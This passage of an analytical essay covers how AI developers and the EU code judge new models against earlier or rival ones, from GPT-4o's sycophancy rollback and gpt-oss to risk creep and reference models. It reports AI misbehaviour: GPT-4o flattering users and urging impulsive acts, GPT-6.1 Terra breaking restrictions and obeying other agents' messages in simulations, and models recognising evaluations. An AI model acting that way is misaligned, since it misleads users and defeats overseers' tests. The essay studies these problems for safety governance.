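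AI researchers accused OpenAI of lowering its standards of transparency. *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, a later TechCrunch article, reports the company's reply that GPT-4.1 was better and faster than GPT-4o but had no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as speech) and no new ways of interacting with the model. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model's safety considerations were substantial but different from those of a frontier model. TechCrunch also reported that when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, it opened a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish its internal evaluations more often.

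As an argument from precedent, the reply resembles the a fortiori test: earlier releases were acceptable, and GPT-4.1 added nothing to the case against release. Whether it added nothing depends on which factors are on the list. A model can become easier to misuse without gaining a new modality or way of interacting. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a company that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses, found GPT-4.1 more open to deliberate misuse than its predecessor. SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding such problems, but OpenAI had published no safety report on GPT-4.1 that readers could compare with SplxAI's results.

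The missing system card for GPT-4.1 does not show that OpenAI skipped testing. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that OpenAI ran safety evaluations on every candidate model. It checked for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, only in "potentially frontier models", and it described its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches". Whether OpenAI called a model a frontier model therefore affected how much it tested as well as how much it published. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models launched the same month as GPT-4.1, and determined that neither reached the "High" threshold in any category.

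A missing system card also makes later comparisons harder to check. In the GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, OpenAI matched each new model with an older one it succeeded. It matched the smallest version of GPT-5 with GPT-4.1 nano, whose family had no card. Researchers had a similar problem with the surgical meshes whose FDA summaries were missing. The problem is less serious here because OpenAI could test both models again, and it put evaluations of the smaller GPT-5 models in an appendix.

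### How the GPT-4o update passed review

OpenAI had put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and had since released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. Each update combined many small changes to the later stages of training, in which the model first learns from examples of ideal answers and then goes through reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer.

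The April update combined candidate improvements to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users. Users sometimes reward agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the model more agreeable. The model's memory of a user also made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

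The updated model then went through OpenAI's usual checks:

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the update |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
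| A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Favourable |

People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. The company was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not yet turned that research into release tests. Some expert testers worried more about a change in tone and style. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a vague complaint against good scores and satisfied users. It chose to launch, and later called this "the wrong call".

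The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

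OpenAI published two accounts of GPT‑4o's sycophancy within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised that more users would test models before deployment. In the second, OpenAI changed its approval process. It said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as grounds for blocking one, even on impressions alone and even when A/B tests looked good. It was adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an optional early trial phase for some releases. It also concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and said it would explain the known limitations of minor updates too.

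### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI compared the GPT-4o update with earlier versions on mathematics, coding, resistance to malicious users and other familiar measures. The comparison was probably accurate on those measures, but it left out sycophancy, just as the description of model B left out its ability to find unknown software flaws. OpenAI admitted that its tests sometimes lag behind what it learns in practice. Tests built up over earlier updates tend to measure the faults a company already knows about.

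The favourable A/B test was also weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups, then checked it with a test that counted thumbs-ups. If users like flattery, the same error affects both the training and the test. Similarly, Ariane 5's backup unit failed because it ran the same software as the main one. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge them rather than improving their answers. Asking more people whether they like such a model will not reveal the problem.

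A brief trial can also end before some harms become apparent. A user can judge at once whether an answer is pleasant, but may take weeks to find out that it encouraged a bad decision. Small trials also miss rare harms. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a test of 3,000 conversations has a 74% chance of containing no such case (0.9999^3000 ≈ 0.74). At the same rate, if 500 million people each have one conversation in a week, about 50,000 will go badly wrong.

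The way people used ChatGPT had also changed. OpenAI said that people had started asking it for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. GPT-4o launched around that earlier time, so part of its record came from a period when flattery would have done less damage. Even if a company keeps a model the same, the model's old record may no longer apply once people use it differently.

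When testers said the update felt slightly off, OpenAI could have delayed it, asked them for examples, and written a test to measure the problem. That might have taken days, a short delay for an update with no safety-related deadline. The testers' concerns may have seemed a weaker reason to cancel the update at the time than they do in hindsight. Nobody outside the company knows how often testers find a new version slightly off when nothing is wrong, and a company that blocked every such update would release very few.

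OpenAI has since developed deployment simulation, a check that relies less on a fixed set of questions. It replays past conversations, with measures to protect privacy, and has a candidate model write new replies. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) reports that the method improved risk estimates for the GPT-5 series, exposed a fault called calculator hacking before release, and made models less likely to recognise that OpenAI was evaluating them. If OpenAI had used it on the April version of GPT-4o, the model would probably have given many flattering replies, though someone would still have had to recognise flattery as a fault. The method is weaker for new abilities because there are no past conversations involving them to replay.

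### System cards that build on earlier ones

OpenAI now publishes safety documents for many updates that it might once have released without them. Several of these documents rely on an earlier system card, so readers need to know which claims are based on new tests and which are carried over from the older model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) distinguishes fairly clearly between what carried over from GPT-5 and what was tested anew. It describes the safeguards as largely the same as GPT-5's, and reports new tests for disallowed content, for images combined with harmful requests, and for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI also tested for emotional reliance and for responses to users who may be experiencing delusions or mania, two tests it had recently added to its standard review. The addendum has no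 separate section on sycophancy, although OpenAI may have tested for it without publishing the results.

For the most severe risks, OpenAI treated GPT-5.1 as "High" in biology and chemistry, as it had GPT-5, and applied the matching safeguards. This is a sound use of precedent because it errs on the side of caution. If GPT-5.1 was less dangerous, the company applied stricter safeguards than it needed. Carrying over a finding that a model is below a threshold is riskier, since a mistake leaves a dangerous model without protection. For cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, OpenAI tested near-final versions of GPT-5.1 rather than relying on GPT-5's results alone, and concluded that they had no plausible chance of reaching "High".

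The new behavioural tests found some slight declines, whose size depended on which earlier version was used as the source case. GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August version of its predecessor in every category of disallowed content, but slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI reported both comparisons, released the model and promised further investigation. This does not necessarily break its promise to treat behaviour as a reason to block a launch, because the declines were small and the model had still improved since August, but a series of such declines would be risk creep.

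A month later, the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* introduced GPT-5.2 and said that OpenAI's approach to safeguards was largely the same as the one described for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Readers have to go back to two earlier documents to learn what that approach was. The statement also covers only the safeguards, and two models with the same filters, monitoring and refusal training can still behave differently. A developer can therefore reuse a description of its methods but needs new tests to know whether they work as well on the new model.

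The GPT-6.1 Terra card of 26 October 2026 raises the separate question of what the model should be compared with. Terra is OpenAI's mid-priced model for everyday work. As a product, it succeeded GPT-5.6 Terra, which the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated as "High" for both biological and cyber risks. But OpenAI issued GPT-6.1 Terra's card as an addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra, a larger and more expensive model it had assessed in September.

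The performance figures support comparing GPT-6.1 Terra either with GPT-5.6 Terra, the model it replaced, or with Astra, which was already on sale. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* called the new model a significant step up from its predecessor. At medium effort, it scored 15 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Terra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional computer work. On the same test, it was no more capable than Astra, matching its score at a tenth of the price per token (the small unit of text by which developers pay).

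OpenAI repeated many of its tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on harmful requests, users under 18, images, jailbreaks, health, invented facts, deception of users, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. It also gives MentalHealthBench a separate section, which OpenAI's original *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) did not. Other tests examined whether Terra respects warnings and the automatic review of its actions.

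Some of these results show why similar ability is not enough. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Terra for faster, better-performing AI agents*, reports that Terra broke restrictions in nearly 30% of simulated runs, using unauthorised methods to complete tasks. In 13.75% of cases it took unauthorised actions after coming across messages from other AI agents. It did better on some other measures, and such simulations may be much harder than ordinary work, so these are not rates for everyday use. But a model that is no more capable than Astra can still be less obedient. Comparing abilities helps to estimate the most a criminal could do with the model, but is little help in predicting what the model will do unprompted.

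Terra's lower price also matters because it could lead to more use. OpenAI recommended Terra for high-volume work such as entering invoices into accounting software. If it misbehaved as often per task as Astra but did ten times as many tasks, it would cause ten times as many incidents.

Terra inherits mostly the explanation around the tests from Astra's card, which discusses how OpenAI's alignment tests relate to training and how evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, limits their results. The caution applies to Terra as well, since OpenAI's researchers found evidence of this awareness in Terra. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's use of tools outside the company for misaligned behaviour, which takes significant computing power. An addendum for a much cheaper model should state whether the same monitoring applies, because the developer earns less from each task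 to pay for it.

An addendum can contain extensive new testing. OpenAI published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model meant for life-science research, four days after Terra's addendum. It lists new evaluations of laboratory protocols, virology and the entry of coronaviruses into cells, and has sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI had made the model more useful in biology and tested it heavily for biological danger. It did not match its testing to what had changed in the GPT-4o update.

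### When a small update needs a full assessment

There is a good case for keeping a shorter procedure. OpenAI published five documents in the 75 days between 3 September and 17 November 2026: the Astra card, an October update in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the Terra and Rosalind addenda, and a card for GPT-6.2. The Astra card runs to more than 70 pages and includes work by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an outside safety group. If every update needed as much work, testers would have less time for each, and the testing of models with truly new abilities would suffer most. Delay can also be dangerous. OpenAI's change to GPT-4o's system prompt on that Sunday night was another update made with little testing, but waiting weeks for a full assessment would have left the flattering model in use.

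The size of a change in version number does not show which procedure a release needs. In late September, Hale reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026) that GPT-6.1 was likely to face delays. GPT-6.2 followed GPT-6 by less than three months, yet OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first public model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI published a separate *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) with new assessments of biological, cyber and self-improvement abilities.

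Reaching a capability threshold is a reason for a full assessment, but the April update to GPT-4o went wrong without coming near one. A better sign is a change in the model, its training or its use that none of the planned tests measures. The April update had two such signs before launch: a new reward signal that could favour flattery, and a difference that testers noticed but the scores did not explain. GPT-4.1's improvement in programming was a reason to check whether the model had also become more useful for cyberattacks. If OpenAI ran such a check, publishing the result would have answered its critics better than saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

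The longer procedure could start by testing the part of the model that changed and expand only if the first results were worrying. For GPT-4o, that would have meant a test for sycophancy and a longer trial with users, without a new study of biological weapons. European rules also allow a reduced assessment for some models, under their own conditions.

Developers will miss some changes, so they also need a trigger for full reassessment that does not depend on noticing them. They can compare each update with the last fully assessed model, as the FDA's rule on planned changes suggests, and reassess fully once the total difference passes a set limit. Even then, equal scores can mislead. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues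 that similar scores suggest developers are losing ground, because tests become more misleading and the challenge grows as models advance. The scores alone cannot settle whether he is right. But if a new model is better at recognising tests, the same score is weaker evidence of good behaviour, and the developer needs another kind of evidence before treating the two models as equivalent.

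## gpt-oss: risk measured against rivals' models

A developer can also use another company's model as a precedent. OpenAI did this in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a pair of language models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had withdrawn its April update to GPT-4o, but it could not take back weights that people had already downloaded. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by arguing that other companies had already published models that were nearly as capable.

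### The study behind the release

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) examined how dangerous a determined attacker could make gpt-oss. Developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often their models refused harmful requests, but refusals give little protection once someone can modify the weights. The OpenAI team therefore also tested versions of the larger gpt-oss model it had adapted to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. It assumed the attacker had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

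The team compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's own o3, whose weights were not public. Attackers could already get the open models, so comparing gpt-oss with them measured its marginal risk. The comparison with o3 checked total risk. OpenAI had already determined that o3 was below its "High" threshold in biology and cybersecurity, so if gpt-oss did no better on the same tests, it was probably below "High" too.

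In biology, the adapted gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other tests. On outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the two models scored about the same on average. The adapted gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model. It scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model on SecureBio's tests, even when DeepSeek's model could browse the web. On a new test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models even before OpenAI adapted it. On most tests, though, at least one other open model scored about as well as the unadapted gpt-oss.

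In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. On simulated networks that required a sequence of steps, every model scored zero without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools. The team compared gpt-oss only with o3 here, so the results concern its total risk and do not show how much risk it added beyond that of other open models.

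Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to biological risk but did not substantially advance what the best models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, though the company's process also considers threat models and available safeguards.

The comparison with o3 is fairly good evidence, because OpenAI could give both models the same tests and the conclusion doesn't depend on what rivals do. But it assumes that OpenAI was right about o3, and it relies on tests that mostly used harmless tasks as stand-ins for steps in an attack. The comparison with the open models is harder to interpret. OpenAI lacked the capacity to adapt all the rival models as it had adapted gpt-oss, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous beside them than it was. The team could not measure the gap that matters, which is between gpt-oss and a rival when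 each is at its most dangerous. The margins of error on some tests were also several percentage points wide, as large as some of the gaps between models.

OpenAI relied more on the comparison with available technology than it had in earlier releases because it could do so little about misuse after publishing the weights. This makes some sense, since one more model changes little if attackers already have an equally good one. But if OpenAI was wrong about what attackers already had, it could not correct the mistake.

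### Four baselines for marginal risk

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examine this kind of comparison in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general. Catastrophes are rare, so nobody can estimate their total probability well, but assessors can often tell whether a model makes one more likely. To do so, they have to choose a baseline.

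In an example with invented numbers, the risk of a serious attack is 100 units a year when attackers have no AI, and it rises as they get better tools. A company's new model would bring the risk to 210. Its rule is to accept an increase of up to 10%.

| Baseline: the best tool attackers have | Risk with that tool | Increase from the new model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 110% | Withhold |
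| The AI tools of 2021 | 110 | 91% | Withhold |
| The company's last model | 180 | 17% | Withhold |
| A rival's model | 200 | 5% | Release |

The model and the rule are the same in every row, so the verdict changes only because the baseline does. If the rival's model is available, the company has a serious argument, since withholding its own model would prevent only the last 10 units. But earlier AI models account for another 100 units, and each may have passed the same test.

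Companies use more than one baseline. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model reaches the second of three biological and chemical risk tiers if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, suggests the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for help with novel weapons. Because these baselines are fixed, a rival's new model cannot keep a company's own model below the threshold. It can still affect which safeguards the company requires once its model has crossed the threshold. The comparison with models already available also came up in the 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5.

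Other industries rarely take a competitor as the baseline. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The nearest parallel they offer is research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory adds relatively little risk if several already work with the same virus, though those laboratories are strictly regulated.

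### Clauses that let safeguards follow rivals

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company | Provision as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
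| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a "High" or "Critical" model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Might adjust the security of a model's weights if public models with weaker security had similar abilities |
| Meta | Counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considered what a model added to available tools, including open-weight models |
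| Amazon | Considered what a model added to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Under Meta's definition, if Meta and a rival each released a model that could enable the same attack, neither model would count as critical, because the attack could happen with the other one alone. Courts have faced this problem. In an example from the GovAI brief, a worker breathes asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to make him ill. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine, but some courts would still hold all the owners liable.

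An open release also changes the baseline against which other companies measure risk. After OpenAI published gpt-oss, Microsoft could count it among the open-weight models already available when assessing one of its own models.

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a model, and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim. The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

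OpenAI was still applying that framework on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change the framework to reflect more capable models and the environments in which they operate. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the planned change as a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023.

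The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI added in May 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and Europe, may limit how far OpenAI can use the clause. Under the framework's deployment rules, OpenAI does not deploy a model without further measures if the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds an acceptable level. The rules make no exception for what rivals do, but OpenAI decides what level is acceptable, which makes the legal limit less strict.

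### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The policy made an exception because of rivals only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and then only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic added the broader clause about competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

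Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now distinguishes between the measures it plans to take regardless of what other companies do and those it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. Governments had also moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness and economic growth. Anthropic thought it might be impossible for one company to provide the safeguards that the most capable models would need. The research organisation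 RAND had described its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

These reasons rest on the argument that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

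Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw a broken promise. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, and others asked why any company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

The critics have a point about timing. A promise to pause matters most when pausing is hard, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before reaching the levels where it expected the safeguards to be most difficult to provide. In its favour, Anthropic made the change openly, as a court does when it overrules a precedent instead of reinterpreting it. It could have kept the promise in name by defining the safeguards for later levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

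Anthropic still commits to delaying, if necessary, models that could fully automate its research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress, but only in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither commitment therefore applies if even one competitor at the frontier is careless. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but outsiders cannot hold it to a pause it has not committed to.

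Anthropic's current policy also sets rules for arguments from marginal risk. If Anthropic finds that the industry's total risk is high and relies partly on such an argument to go ahead, it must report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and Anthropic's separate trust must approve the risk report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Comparison with rivals can also raise standards, because Anthropic has promised a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own and no more expensive.

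### Why matching a rival can add risk

A company that lowers its safeguards to match a rival's has to know that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would add little risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish any of this reliably.

Companies struggle to assess their own models, as Anthropic's experience with its thresholds shows, and they know less about a competitor's. Published results may come from different tests or exaggerate what a model can do, and outsiders may not see all of its safeguards. A company under commercial pressure may also be too ready to believe that its competitor is careless. The gpt-oss study compared the model with open-weight rivals, which are the easiest to examine because anyone can download them. Even so, SecureBio's tests left out Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which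 came out after it had completed its analysis. Companies have occasionally tested each other's models, which helps, but a developer can change its safeguards afterwards.

Even if the company has assessed the rival correctly, the extra risk from deliberate misuse is small only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from having both. Williams and colleagues doubt that all three conditions hold. A criminal may know of only the most famous model, and two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either is alone.

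Accidental harms grow with the number of users. Suppose a model without a particular safeguard seriously damages the mental health of one user in a million each year. A rival with 20 million users drops the safeguard, and 20 people a year are harmed. If a company with 500 million users then drops it too, the total rises to 520. Both models harm users at the same rate, but the larger company's model causes 96% of the harm.

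The risk that a model escapes human control also increases with the number of models that could escape. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, almost double. Several escaped models might also make one another more dangerous.

Safety standards can erode even if every company assesses its rivals correctly. If each company is allowed to match the least careful one, a single company that relaxes its standards can lower them for all. Standards can also erode slowly, through risk creep.

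The companies' frameworks contain partial answers to these objections. Because OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival, two companies with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other. But the promise would not stop OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to just above those of a developer with no such rule. Google DeepMind argues that some protections do little good unless the whole industry adopts them. This is convincing for the security of weights, because a thief who cannot steal one model may be able to steal an equally capable one elsewhere. It does not apply to accidental harms, where a safeguard protects the company's own users whatever competitors do. In its 2025 clause, Anthropic relied on the increase in risk being small, and promised to press the US government to regulate if the company lowered its safeguards.

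Williams and colleagues themselves see the appeal of not spending money on measures that would make the world no safer. That argument is strongest when a rival has already published the weights of an equally capable model that attackers know about and can easily use. The gpt-oss release came close to this case in biology, though gpt-oss was somewhat more capable than the open-weight models already available.

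### How small increases add up

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could bring models to "High" or "Critical" levels without an obvious jump from one release to the next. Because of this risk creep, they recommended that developers consider total risk as well as marginal risk.

Suppose that each release may add 5% to the risk of the one before. If the first model's risk is R₀, the risk after n more releases can be as high as

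Rₙ = R₀ × 1.05ⁿ

Under a fixed baseline, every model's risk must stay within 5% of R₀, however many models came before it.

| Further releases | Each compared with the last | Each compared with the first model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 × R₀ | 1.05 × R₀ |
| 5 | 1.28 × R₀ | 1.05 × R₀ |
| 10 | 1.63 × R₀ | 1.05 × R₀ |
| 20 | 2.65 × R₀ | 1.05 × R₀ |

Twenty increases of 5% come to more than 100% because each one applies to a total that has already grown. The risk passes twice its starting level at the fifteenth release. If five companies each release four models a year, and each compares its model with the latest one from any of them, the risk can reach 2.65 times its original level in a year. This can happen without any company breaking the rule or releasing a model much riskier than its own last one.

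The table shows the maximum risk the rule allows. Actual risk could rise more slowly, or fall as safeguards improve. It could also rise faster, because a 5% increase may be too small to measure, like the small losses of safety in chains of medical devices. A fixed baseline makes the total increase easier to detect, because an assessor who cannot distinguish the twentieth model's risk from the nineteenth's may easily distinguish it from the first's.

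A fixed baseline has its own problems. As time passes, assessors have to guess what a novice could have done with the tools of 2021, because the novices they can now recruit have used much better ones. The baseline can also become unrealistic, since withholding a dangerous model may prevent little harm if another company has irreversibly published a similar one. And if the first company to release a model uses up the whole 5%, later companies can fairly ask why they get no allowance. A developer could meet some of these objections by using the latest available model to estimate what a release would change, and a fixed baseline to limit how far the total may rise.

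European transport regulation has a stricter principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Williams and colleagues describe it as requiring a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This replaces 1.05 with 1 in the formula above, so the permitted risk of each new system stays the same no matter how many are released.

The principle would be harder to apply to AI. When a railway replaces its old signals, the risk from the old ones goes away. A new AI model usually joins others that people continue to use, so twenty models, each no more dangerous than the last, can together create much more risk than one did. The result also depends on which existing model counts as the state of the art. If a developer may choose the least protected model on the market, it can satisfy the principle with equally weak safeguards.

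## The EU code's safe reference models

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer may skip some safety work on a new model if it closely resembles a "safe reference model". The code sets conditions for which existing models can serve as this source case and for what counts as close resemblance.

### Legal standing and enforcement

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can designate others, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code describes one way to meet these duties. Its rules on reference models are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose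 AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, published on 10 July 2025.

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act. The Commission has confirmed that the code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, but following it is not conclusive proof. A developer could therefore satisfy every condition for using a reference model and still, in principle, breach the Act.

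The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and require corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), so the Office has to rely heavily on what developers report about their own models.

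### Which models can be references

A model is a safe reference only for a particular systemic risk. Developers must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The same model could be a reference for manipulation but not for cyberattacks. For each risk, it must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the code appeared, or it has completed the code's full assessment. In the second case, the developer must have found the risk acceptable and the AI Office must have received the model's report.
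2. The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, safeguards, propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (what its tools and setting allow it to do).
3. The developer has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

In the full assessment, the developer identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

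The code presumes that a developer knows its own models well enough. For another company's model, it presumes this only if the developer has everything needed to carry out the full assessment itself, including the weights. This makes it hard to use a rival's closed model as a reference. A rival's open-weight model is a borderline case, because the developer has the weights but may know little about how the rival trained it.

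### When a new model is similar enough

A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than its reference if it passes three tests, again separately for each risk.

The scenario test requires the developer to look for ways the new model could cause serious harm. The model passes if the developer does not reasonably foresee any scenario materially different from those for the reference model.

The benchmark test requires the new model to score no higher than the reference on any relevant benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error". The benchmarks can be quick to run, but they must be at least state of the art. The developer may disregard a minor gain in capability if it does not materially increase the risk.

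The difference test covers what the benchmarks miss. There must be no known difference in design, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that the developer could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

The benchmark test resembles the a fortiori test, with scores in place of factors. The difference test is closer to substantial equivalence in US device law, because a new feature can defeat the comparison even if nobody listed it in advance. This is an advantage over a fixed list. But the test covers only *known* differences and reasonable grounds for concern, so a developer that investigates less will find fewer reasons to fail its own model.

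The code partly guards against this by requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The developer must also allow for uncertainty with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", both when it applies the benchmark and difference tests and when it judges how well it knows the reference model. The code does not specify how wide the margin should be, and does not mention a margin for the scenario test.

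The size of the margin can decide the result. Suppose two models would each answer 60% of questions correctly in the long run, and the developer gives each of them a benchmark of 200 questions. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points. By chance alone, the scores will differ by up to about 9.6 points 95% of the time. A developer that treated every difference in that range as measurement error could accept a new model that scored 69% against the reference's 60%. That is not a negligible margin, so a benchmark this small cannot establish that the models are equal. If both models scored 60% and the developer wanted 95% confidence that the new one was no more than 2 points better, it would need about 3,250 questions. It could manage with fewer if the models tended to miss the same questions.

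A noisy test should therefore make it harder for a model to qualify. If the developer cannot run a larger test, it can require the new model to score clearly below the reference.

### What the status saves

The code exempts similarly safe or safer models from four duties:

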